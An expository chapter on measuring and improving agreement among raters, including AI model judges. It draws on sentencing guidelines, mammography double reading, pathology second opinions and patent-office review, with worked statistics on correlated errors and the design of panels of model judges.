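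Pairwise comparison doesn't require raters to share a scale, and researchers can convert the results into scores afterward. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues did this to put fines, community orders and prison terms on one scale of severity. They had first tried asking people to rate each sentence against a common benchmark, which in this method is often a year in prison, but they dropped the method because the answers in the pilot varied so much. Even if people agree to score a year in prison as 100, they can disagree about whether a fine is a 5 or a 30.

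They then asked which of two sentences was more severe. Everyone in the pilot chose the one that ranks higher in the official guidelines, which gave the order of the sentences but not the distances between them. So the researchers asked 21 magistrates how often one sentence could be more punitive than the other, considering all kinds of offenders and all versions of each sentence. A method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927 converts these proportions into distances:

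proportion of times A is more severe than B = Φ(s_A − s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the severity scores, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. If the magistrates are evenly split, the two scores are equal. If they judge A more severe 75% of the time, the scores are 0.67 apart, and at 90% they are 1.28 apart. The formula is very similar to the one for reward models, and Pina-Sánchez and colleagues got nearly the same scale with the reward-model formula.

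When raters always prefer one answer to another, their comparisons show which is better but not by how much, because no finite distance between the two fits the results. A developer who compares excellent answers with terrible ones therefore also needs some answers of middling quality, which sometimes win and sometimes lose, to connect the two ends of the scale.

The researchers checked their scale by splitting the magistrates into two groups of ten, and the two groups' scores were very similar. But the researchers had asked about only seven of the 55 possible pairs and treated most of the others as obvious, so the groups had few chances to differ. The researchers also scored prison terms longer than three months by extending a straight line through the scores for one, two and three months, so the relative severity of two and ten years is based on that assumption rather than on the magistrates'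 answers.

Comparisons also can't show whether an answer is good enough. Rewards of 1 and 2 predict exactly the same choices as rewards of 101 and 102, so there is no natural threshold for an acceptable answer. In Lyu and Thompson's data, one fine-tuned judge ordered answers better when it scored them in groups, with examples, than when it scored them one at a time, but its average scores for whole tasks agreed less with the workers'. It was mostly ranking the answers within each group, so five poor answers could get much the same scores as five good ones.

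A reference case can supply the missing line between acceptable and unacceptable replies. The developer picks a reply that the rule's owner considers barely acceptable, and raters compare it with new replies to the same prompt. A new reply passes if it wins at least half of its comparisons. Each prompt needs its own reference reply, so this is practical for a test that the developer runs many times but not for a million different prompts. Ordinary comparisons are enough if the developer only wants to train a model to prefer better answers.

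### Choosing, hiding and replacing reference cases

Suppose a developer wants raters to score how honestly a reply conveys uncertainty, from 1 to 5. A user asks when a castle was built, and the surviving records disagree. Part of the reference set might look like this:

| Reply | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It was built in 1180." | 1 | Hides the disagreement |
| Four paragraphs that give 1180 as fact and end by noting that AI can make mistakes | 2 | The warning would fit any reply |
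| "Probably 1180, but I'm not certain." | 3 | Admits doubt but doesn't explain it |
| "One record gives 1180 and another gives 1210." | 5 | Says exactly what is in doubt |
| Four paragraphs that give both dates and explain why historians disagree | 5 | Same, with more detail |

The set includes long replies that score 2 and others that score 5, so raters can't use length as a shortcut. It also covers both ends of the scale. The rule's owner and two other people should score each candidate case separately before they discuss it. If they still disagree after the discussion, the case is unsuitable as a reference, though it may show that the rule needs work.

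About half of the cases should be close to a boundary, like the replies that score 2 and 3. Semsarian and colleagues describe a study in which 11 specialists graded prostate images with a kappa of 0.76 when the patterns were classic and 0.27 when they were borderline. Raters who train and test only on classic cases will seem ready well before they can grade borderline cases consistently.

New raters can begin with a short illustrated guide and then take a test on cases they haven't seen. Those who do badly can work through about 40 practice cases with feedback. To keep an easier second test from looking like progress, half of the raters can take one test before training and another after, while the other half take the same two tests in reverse order. According to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*, new readers in Australian breast screening must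 complete 2,000 practice readings before they can report mammograms on their own. They then receive monthly biopsy results and a quarterly report on the cancers they found and missed. A developer can similarly treat a new rater's first few hundred verdicts as practice and leave them out of the training data.

After training, the developer should mix unmarked reference cases into the ordinary workload, perhaps one in every twenty replies. These should be new cases, because raters may recognize the ones used in training. A rater who scores 200 replies a week will then score 40 hidden cases in four weeks. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average error over 40 cases will usually be within 0.3 points of the rater's true bias, so a drift of half a point should be visible. Repeating some of the hidden cases a few months later, in a new order, separates a lasting change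 from occasional inconsistency. If one rater has drifted, more training may help. If everyone has drifted in the same direction, the owner should decide whether the raters or the reference verdicts are now wrong.

Reference cases become less useful as raters start to remember them and as newer models' replies stop resembling the old ones. Replacing a quarter of the set every few months leaves enough old cases to connect the new scale with the previous one. When the owner changes a verdict, the developer should keep the old verdict and its date. Before comparing a new model's scores with those of last year's model, the developer should have today's raters rescore a sample of last year's replies, mixed in with the new ones and with the original scores hidden.

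## Using several raters and combining their judgments

Raters trained on the same reference cases still make mistakes. Asking more than one of them works well if they make different mistakes. In a simulation built from real readings of breast biopsies, second opinions reduced the error rate from 24.7% to 18.1%. But nine AI models from seven companies were together only about as useful as two independent judges, because they tended to get the same questions wrong.

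### How much another rater adds

Suppose each rater's score is the right score plus an error, and the errors average zero and have variance σ². If the errors are independent, the sum of n of them has variance nσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

The average of four independent ratings has half the noise of a single rating, measured as a standard deviation, and halving the noise again takes sixteen ratings. Averaging does not reduce any bias that the raters share.

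Now let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if one rater's error tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same error. There are n(n − 1) ways to pick a first and a second rater, and each adds ρσ² to the variance of the sum:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent raters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the group is worth:

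effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.4, averaging nine raters reduces error only as much as averaging 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1, independent raters. A hundred such raters are equivalent to 2.46 independent ones. For a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, however many raters are added.

| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters | Upper limit |
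|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A developer can estimate ρ only on cases with trusted answers. Without those answers, the developer can't tell whether raters agree because they are right or because they share an error.

### Either rater, both raters or a majority

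Scores can be averaged, but pass-or-fail verdicts need a rule for disagreements, and that rule determines which kind of error becomes more common. For example, two readers might each catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients, with independent errors. If either reader can recall a patient, together they catch 96% of cancers (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and wrongly flag 19% of healthy patients (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both must agree, they catch 64% of cancers (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients (0.1 × 0.1).

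| Rule | Cancers caught | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 10% |
| Either reader may recall | 96% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 90% | 3% |

The first two-reader rule catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms, and the second does the opposite. Only adding a third reader improves both figures. The readers are equally skilled and agree equally often in every row, so kappa could not be used to tell which rule a hospital was using.

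Shared errors shrink these gains. If 15 of every 100 cancers don't show up on the scan, and each reader finds 80 of the other 85, two readers together find about 85 instead of 96.

The same choice arises when several raters check AI replies for safety. A model trained on their verdicts will learn to be more cautious than the typical rater wants if any one of them can fail a reply, and more permissive if all of them must agree to fail it.

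### Double reading of mammograms

One radiologist normally reads a screening mammogram in the United States. The European standard is two readers, with a third who decides when they disagree, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

In a large English study reported in AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening*, double reading with arbitration recalled fewer women and found more cancers than the first reader alone, as in the last row of the table. The first reader recalled 4.76% of women and the second picked out another 1.4%, so recalling every woman picked out by either reader would have meant a rate of about 6.2%. Arbitration cut this to 4.08%. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women, up from 0.80%.

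The cancers that only the second reader found were less dangerous on average. The invasive ones measured 14.2 mm, against 16.7 mm for those the first reader found, and a larger share were low-grade. Finding a tenth more cancers may therefore increase the benefit by less than a tenth.

Without arbitration, the extra cancers that a second radiologist finds come with more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which neither radiologist knew the other's decision. Adding the women whom only the second radiologist recalled raised the number of cancers detected by 13% (from 616 to 698) and the number of false alarms by 23%. About 13% of these extra recalls found a cancer, compared with 21% of the first radiologist's recalls.

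In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight Dutch radiologists detected more cancers when they double-read mammograms and discussed their disagreements. Sensitivity rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, and 37 (25%) of the 148 extra referrals led to a cancer diagnosis. In these discussions, the radiologists dismissed only one cancer that the first reader had flagged. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 extra cancers, so the benefit depended heavily on who the second reader was.

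Second readers also need to form their own opinion, but British reporting systems let them look up the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, an analysis of a trial at 46 English centers, found that second readers who could see a recall tended to copy it. Many centers sent only disagreements to arbitration, so a copied recall could go through without a third person looking at it.

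### Deciding which scans need a second reader

Having two radiologists read every mammogram takes a lot of their time, so a Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could choose which mammograms need a second reader. About 106,000 women received either ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software sent most scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it also helped the radiologists look for cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower in the AI group, and that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading.

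*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which now include cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 18% with AI, which is within the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

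Most of that gain in sensitivity comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, since only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. Many of the extra cancers would probably have otherwise gone undetected for at least two years. These figures can't show whether finding them early saves lives or leads to unnecessary treatment.

The radiologists in the AI group saw the software's findings, so the trial did not test an independent AI reader. It also can't separate the effect of choosing scans from the effect of helping radiologists read them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists worked without seeing the AI's results. Any scan above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. When the researchers replaced one of the two radiologists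 with AI, the AI and the remaining radiologist found about as many cancers as two radiologists did.

### Twelve strategies for second opinions in pathology

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of choosing which cases should get a second opinion. Each of 115 pathologists had read 60 breast biopsies alone and classified each one as benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), cancer confined to the milk ducts, or invasive cancer. The researchers combined these readings into more than five million sets of three. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. Otherwise the third one decided, and if all three differed, the researchers used the middle diagnosis. They counted a diagnosis as an error if it differed from the consensus of three experts.

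| Cases that got a second opinion | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Only those first diagnosed as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those where the pathologist wanted one or policy required it | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, with high-volume pathologists only | 14.3% |

Agreement rose along with accuracy, from a kappa of 0.58 between two single readings to 0.71 between two verdicts that included second opinions.

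About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of these require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. Pathologists rarely get those cases wrong (3.9% in this study), so the rule prevents few errors, although each one may be serious. Letting pathologists ask for a second opinion when they wanted one worked better. Requested and required opinions together achieved about five-sixths of the gain from getting a second opinion on every case.

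High-volume pathologists working alone had an error rate of 21.5%. They erred less often than the average pathologist working alone but more often than average pathologists who got second opinions on every case.

Some strategies for choosing which cases get a second opinion can correct only one kind of error. When only diagnoses of atypia or worse got a second opinion, the share of benign biopsies given too serious a final diagnosis fell from 12.9% to 6.0%. But a cancer that the first pathologist called benign never got a second look. Similarly, a patent office that rechecks only its grants would not catch applications it wrongly rejected.

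Single pathologists got 52.2% of atypia cases wrong, and no strategy brought the error rate below 34%. Combining diagnoses still helped because some pathologists erred toward benign and others toward cancer, so their errors partly canceled out. If there had been only two possible verdicts, a majority vote among raters who were wrong more than half the time would have done worse than a single rater. The tie-breaking rule, which chose the middle diagnosis, probably helped too. All three pathologists differed in 12% of the readings of atypia, and since atypia lies near the middle of the scale, the middle diagnosis would often have been right.

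### Discussing a case before deciding

In 1975 Diamond and Zeisel found that sentencing councils, where a judge hears two colleagues' views but still decides alone, modestly reduced disparity. But Anderson and colleagues note that in the Second Circuit study, judges who were used to councils gave sentences no closer to their colleagues' than other judges did.

Both findings could be right. The judges in the Second Circuit experiment read the files alone, so the experiment tested whether councils had taught them a shared standard. It did not test whether a council changes the sentence in the case it discusses.

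How much a sentencing council reduces the spread of sentences depends on how far the sentencing judge is willing to move toward the other judges' views. If three judges have independent views and the sentencing judge moves a fifth of the way toward the average of the other two, the spread falls by 19%. If the court imposes the average of all three views, it falls by 42%.

Discussion, unlike averaging, lets one rater point out a fact that another missed, but it also lets a confident rater talk the others into a mistake. A developer can keep most of the benefit by having raters record their verdicts separately and then discuss only the disagreements. To check whether discussion helped, the developer should compare the revised verdicts with those of people who weren't part of it, since raters may agree afterward only because they persuaded each other. *TASTE* made this comparison and found no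 improvement overall.

AI models can also mislead each other. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer questions, read replies attributed to six named people, and answer again. They used a separate model to estimate how strongly each final answer supported a particular false claim. On questions that invite common misconceptions, average support was 14.2% when the models saw no replies. It fell to 9.0% after six correct replies and rose to 32.6% after six replies that made the false claim. The false replies shifted support more than three times as far as the correct ones did, though support had less room to fall than to rise.

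Guerra and her coauthors then had six model judges rate the same final answers with and without seeing the six people's replies. When shown the replies, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings if the people were right and lower ratings if they were wrong. GPT-5.4-mini and three other models did the opposite, perhaps because an answer looks weaker beside six correct ones. These judges saw people's answers rather than other judges' scores, but Guerra and her coauthors also cite earlier work in which majority opinions raised judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions. Running each model judge separately and combining the verdicts afterward is therefore safer.

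### Panels of model judges

Model judges can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's verdicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more than 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

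Shared errors distort a judge's ratings of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated better models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labeled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong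 9.1% of the time.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A developer would need labeled cases to identify the best judge, but a few hundred labels may cost less than running the other eight judges on every case.

Some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentence pairs, because an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most people. Ambiguity can't be the main explanation, though, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 1.99 on a set of AI answers with fixed labels. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

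Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation between errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
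| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading and 5 small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If three independent judges were each right 92% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The majority vote of the three models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. On a second test, about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average model.

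According to the paper's introduction, mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority vote of the combinations tested. The table contradicts the accuracy claim for RewardBench, where the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strong models, though it was the most accurate on the safety test. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, but poor judges can make very different errors and still be wrong more often than a panel of better judges.

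A large panel can also make a developer overconfident when comparing two models. Ten judges and 100 prompts produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found that 28% of samples showed a statistically significant difference between two sets of answers only if every vote was counted separately. For mathematics, the figure was at most 2%. It is safer to combine the votes on each prompt and count each prompt once.

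For most pipelines, one strong judge and perhaps two others with different weaknesses will be enough. Comparing their errors on about 200 cases with trusted answers will show whether the additional judges help. Coming from different companies is weak evidence that judges are independent. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

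A majority vote treats every rater as equally good. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and prefers answer A, while five others are each right 60% of the time and prefer B. If A and B start out equally likely to be better and the raters' errors are independent, the first rater's verdict favors A by 9 to 1. Each of the other verdicts favors B by 1.5 to 1, and together they favor it by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. So A is slightly more likely to be the better answer, even though it lost the vote 5–1.

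A developer rarely knows how accurate each rater is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from the raters' votes, using an approach that dates from 1979. A program starts with provisional verdicts and checks how often each rater matches them. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the raters who matched most often, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The paper's method, RGPO, drops tied comparisons and gives less weight in training to those on which reliable raters disagree.

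The results were mostly positive. With one standard training method and comparisons from 227 raters, RGPO raised a small Llama model's win rate on a test of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. A small Qwen model's win rate on the same test fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, but the model improved on another test.

Some of the benefit may have come from discarding unclear comparisons. RGPO classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, while simply combining the votes produced 12%. When the researchers instead removed the comparisons that raters felt least confident about, the Llama model reached 45.2%, about half of RGPO's improvement. In a second dataset, they didn't know who the raters were, so they treated the first judgment listed for each comparison as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. The models still improved in most tests, which makes it less certain that the gains came mainly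 from identifying reliable raters.

A more basic objection is that agreement can be a poor measure of reliability. If 70% of raters prefer blunt replies and 30% prefer gentle ones, the program may score the second group as unreliable and reduce its influence further. Model judges that share errors can likewise appear reliable because they agree. When Kohli applied the same 1979 approach to the nine judges, accuracy on the main task fell from 72.0% to 70.7%.

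Hidden reference cases avoid this problem because they compare each rater's judgments with those of the rule's owner instead of with other raters'. But a rater who scores 80% on 40 of these cases could easily have a true accuracy from about 68% to 92%, so small differences in weight would mostly reflect luck. Huang and colleagues found that many of their lowest-scoring raters had judged very few comparisons. New raters should keep the standard weight until they have judged enough cases.

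### When a third rater beats a better instruction

When two raters disagree on a pass-or-fail verdict, one of them must be right, so tossing a coin would settle half of the disputes correctly. A third rater is worth paying for only if they decide far more than half of the disputed cases correctly. Their accuracy on ordinary cases may be higher than their accuracy on disputed ones, which are often harder.

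If disagreements come from occasional slips, having a third rater settle them works very well. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on 18% of replies. A third rater of the same quality will settle 90% of those correctly, which raises overall accuracy to 97.2% with an average of 2.18 judgments per reply.

Adding raters may not help when a rule is unclear. If half of all raters read a phrase one way and half the other, a third rater is no better than a coin flip. If 70% of them misread it, a single rater is right 30% of the time and a majority of three only 22%, so adding raters makes the result worse. Adding a sentence to the guideline to clarify the phrase could fix the problem.

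To find out which situation applies, the developer can have the rule's owner and a third rater separately judge 100 disputed replies. If they agree on fewer than about 60, the result is hard to distinguish from chance, and the developer should ask the raters for their reasons and rewrite the rule. If they agree on 85, the third rater is clearly useful. A better instruction is a one-time expense, but in a collection of 100,000 replies with 18% disputed, third opinions would cost at least $18,000 at Lambert's prices, money that could instead buy judgments of new replies.

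Sometimes raters understand the rule but lack the knowledge to apply it. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, four small judge models scored correct answers 3.91 out of 5 on average and wrong answers 2.32. When the prompt included the right answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Adding more judges of the same kind would have made the first two averages more precise but would not have widened the gap between them.

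Among the biopsies, the first two pathologists needed a third opinion in only 3.7% of readings of invasive cancer, and a slip by one of them was usually easy to correct. For atypia, they needed one in 55.9% of readings, and many errors remained afterward. When disputes are concentrated in one category like this, a developer should work on its definition before hiring more raters.

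## Checking whether higher agreement has brought in bias

Adding raters does not remove an error they all share, and a reform meant to increase agreement can introduce such an error. For years, American judges applied a drug-sentencing ratio that the Sentencing Commission itself considered unjustified. At the patent office, a second reviewer could block a patent but could not overturn a rejection. Kappa cannot reveal these errors because it rises when raters converge on any answer, right or wrong.

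### The 100-to-1 ratio for crack cocaine

In 1986 Congress tied minimum sentences for cocaine trafficking to weight. Trafficking 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder brought at least five years in prison, and 50 grams of crack or 5 kilograms of powder brought at least ten. The Sentencing Commission used the same 100-to-1 ratio in its guidelines, with ranges that started above Congress's minimums.

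The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015) shows that 78.7% of the people sentenced under the crack rules in fiscal 2010 were Black, 13.0% were Hispanic and 7.3% were white. A Black defendant and a white defendant who had each sold 10 grams of crack faced the same five-year minimum, so a researcher who compared similar crack cases could have found no racial gap. The ratio's effect appears only in a comparison with powder cases, because selling 10 grams of powder carried no minimum.

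A rule can affect one group more than another without being wrong. Congress set the crack penalties amid reports that the drug was unusually dangerous, including a false report that it had killed the basketball player Len Bias. But the Commission concluded that the penalties overstated crack's harm relative to powder and fell mostly on low-level offenders. In 1995 it voted to treat equal weights of the two drugs equally and to lengthen sentences for violence and other harms associated with crack. Congress rejected the change, which would have punished actual violence instead of presuming it from the form of the drug.

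In August 2010 the Fair Sentencing Act raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams, which left the powder thresholds about 18 times as high. Federal courts sentenced 4,730 crack offenders in 2010 and 2,366 in 2014. Crack sentences moved closer to powder sentences on average, and crack use continued to decline. The Act was probably only one cause of the fall in cases. The fall had begun after 2008, around the time the Sentencing Commission lowered the crack guideline and the Supreme Court let judges depart from the earlier ratio. The Commission also could not tell whether state prosecutors had taken over some of the cases.

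After the reform, the number of Black crack defendants fell from about 3,720 to about 1,970, based on the reported percentages, and many of those who remained faced lower penalties for the same quantity. But the Black share of crack offenders rose to 83.4%, which alone would make the reform look like a failure. A developer who checks a rule's effect on different groups should therefore measure how many people it affects and how severely, as well as each group's share.

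An error in a shared rule is at least easy to correct everywhere at once. The Commission changed the guideline in 2011 and applied the change to people already in prison. But it did so 16 years after it had voted to treat the two drugs equally. The new ratio is also right only if an offence involving one gram of crack deserves the same punishment as one involving 18 grams of powder.

### The patent office's second pair of eyes

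Patents on ways of doing business, such as Amazon's one-click checkout, drew many complaints in the late 1990s. In March 2000 the patent office responded with a "second pair of eyes" review. *Administrative Patent Levers* (Orozco, 2012) describes how a reviewer spent about an hour on every application that an examiner wanted to allow in Class 705, the main business-method category. Rejected applications got no such review, so in effect an examiner could reject an application alone but needed a second person's agreement to allow it.

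Checking only one kind of verdict can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another. Meurer, in *Patent Examination Priorities*, illustrates examiners' errors with 100 imaginary applications, using numbers that he calls a conjecture. Examiners grant 64 patents, of which 10 should have been refused, and refuse 36 applications, of which 16 deserved a patent. Suppose a second reviewer blocks five of the bad patents but also, out of caution, five good ones:

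| | Examiner alone | With second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 64 | 54 |
| Wrong grants | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong refusals | 16 | 21 |
| All errors | 26 | 26 |
| Error rate among grants | 16% | 9% |

The reviewer has not reduced the number of errors, but an office that checked only its grants would report a great improvement. Before fiscal 2005, the patent office's official quality measure covered only allowed applications, according to the USPTO (2016). The review did very well by that measure, as the office's quality staff reopened none of the Class 705 allowances they checked in fiscal 2001 and only one in 2002. When the office extended the review to all technologies in 2005, the error rate among allowances fell from 5.3% to 4.6%, according to Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice*. None of these figures measure how many good applications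 the office refused.

The allowance rate for business methods fell steeply. The unit's director gave these figures at a meeting that the patent-law blog Patently-O (2005) reported:

| Fiscal year | Allowed | Abandoned | Allowance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 433 | 529 | 45% |
| 2002 | 492 | 1,400 | 26% |
| 2003 | 495 | 2,598 | 16% |
| 2004 | 283 | 2,289 | 11% |

The table starts in fiscal 2001, six months after the review began, so it has no data from before the review. An earlier count, which Orozco takes from the National Academy of Sciences, shows business-method grants rising from 200 in 1995 to nearly 1,000 in 2000, then falling to about 800 in 2003.

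The table also shows that the office allowed slightly more applications in 2003 than in 2001. The allowance rate fell because applicants abandoned almost five times as many applications as in 2001. Applicants may give up because an examiner is strict or because they have gone bankrupt. Applications took about three years, so many of those abandoned in 2002 and 2003 probably dated from the dot-com boom, and companies that had since failed had little reason to pursue them. The 2004 figures look more like the result of stricter examination, because allowances themselves fell by 43%.

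Even then, the second review was only one of several changes. The office had also increased training and required searches of particular databases. By April 2004 the unit was rejecting methods that did not use technology in a "nontrivial" way, although it admitted that no binding precedent supported its test. Hunton & Williams' *2004 Business Methods Customer Partnership Meeting* (2004) reports that the director attributed the low allowance rate only "in part" to closer examination and review.

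In 2005 Patently-O reported that the second review had become a meeting where the examiner explained the decision to two colleagues. The director's unit expected to allow more than 700 applications that year, and by mid-2007 the allowance rate had returned to 20%. This timing suggests the original review had made the office stricter, though nobody has isolated its effect.

Greater strictness would have been an improvement if the earlier patents were bad, but Allison and Tiller (2003) found that Internet business-method patents issued through 1999 were no worse than the average patent on several measures of quality. The National Academy of Sciences was not fully persuaded and asked whether examiners were still missing methods that were commonly used but undocumented.

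The USPTO now checks rejections too. According to its *Quality metrics*, its random sample of about 10,000 decisions a year includes them in proportion to their number. In fiscal 2026 it also began directing extra reviews to areas where its statistics show high deviation. That should help reduce noise, but a search for outliers will miss a mistake that every examiner makes.

AI developers can easily build the same one-sided check, for example by having people verify only the answers that a model judge accepts. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) audited 60 answers and found that the judge had wrongly rejected ten and wrongly accepted none, so rechecking only the accepted answers would have revealed no errors.

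### From judges to prosecutors

A patent application could avoid the patent office's special rules for business methods if the office classified it as something else. Orozco's example is Facebook's application to patent a way of linking the topics that users discuss to their demographics. The office put it in a database category, though it was arguably a business method and would have faced a much more rigorous review if classified as one. When a strict rule governs one decision, an earlier decision about which cases the rule covers can matter more than the rule.

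Critics of the federal sentencing guidelines made a similar argument about prosecutors. Binding guidelines brought judges' average sentences somewhat closer together, but they also made sentences depend more on the charge and the facts in the plea agreement, both of which prosecutors greatly influenced. The legal scholar Stephanos Bibas compared the system to a toothpaste tube, in which squeezing leniency out of the judge's end pushes it toward the prosecutor's.

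In a 1996 survey, about 75% of district judges and chief probation officers said that prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence. Only 8% of judges said they examined the facts behind plea agreements somewhat or very frequently. Lawyers also began negotiating the date of an offense so that a more favorable edition of the guidelines would apply, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Police could affect the sentence even earlier by buying drugs from a dealer repeatedly until the total was large enough for a longer term.

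But the surveys do not all support the toothpaste theory, that sentencing guidelines moved discretion from judges to prosecutors. Judges in one circuit told researchers in 1989 that bargaining over charges and sentences was about as common as before the guidelines. In 1991 most judges said plea agreements caused unwarranted disparity in only some or a few cases, although many probation officers and defense lawyers considered them a source of it. Prosecutors had always had wide discretion, so the guidelines may mainly have increased the effect of choices they were already making.

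Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, measured the effect of those choices by linking records from four federal agencies to follow cases from arrest to sentence. They compared Black and white men who were U.S. citizens in cases from 2007 to 2009. The raw gap in sentence length was about 50%. Differences in arrest offense, criminal history and other recorded characteristics explained most of it, but a gap of about 10% remained.

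Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring a charge with a mandatory minimum against a Black defendant as against a similar white one. Half of the 10% gap between Black and white defendants' sentences disappeared when Starr and Rehavi controlled for these initial charges, and all of it disappeared when they used the mandatory minimum recorded at sentencing. Outside drug cases, gun charges, which add at least five years to a sentence, contributed the most to the gap. Starr and Rehavi repeat a former U.S. attorney's story about a subordinate who wanted to drop the gun charge against a drug dealer because the dealer was a "good ol' boy" with a rifle.

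The researchers do not claim to have proved discrimination, because arrest records leave out facts that might justify different charges. They also note that police decisions could have affected who was arrested and for what. Since the guidelines were already advisory by 2007, the study cannot show that binding guidelines moved disparity from judges to prosecutors.

The study does show why the starting point of a comparison matters. The Sentencing Commission had reported that the gap between Black and white men's sentences grew from 5.5% to 19.5% after the guidelines became advisory. The Commission compared defendants with the same recommended sentence, which already reflected the prosecutor's choices. If prosecutors had charged white defendants more leniently, those defendants' recommended sentences would have been too low. The comparison would then show no disparity when a judge gave equal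 sentences to a Black man and a white man with the same recommendation, even if the white man had committed the more serious crime.

When Starr and Rehavi compared men with similar arrests instead, they found no growth in the racial gap between 2003 and 2009. The gap also did not jump immediately after the Supreme Court's decision in January 2005. Mandatory-minimum charges against Black defendants rose briefly, possibly because some prosecutors were trying to limit judges' new freedom. Looking for a jump after the decision can detect only immediate effects, and the decision applied to every federal court at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

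### Did guidelines make English sentences harsher?

Sentences in England and Wales grew harsher as sentencing guidelines were introduced, but simply comparing average sentences before and after a guideline cannot show whether the guideline caused the increase. If the average sentence had already been rising by half a month a year, it would probably have risen by another half a month in the guideline's first year anyway.

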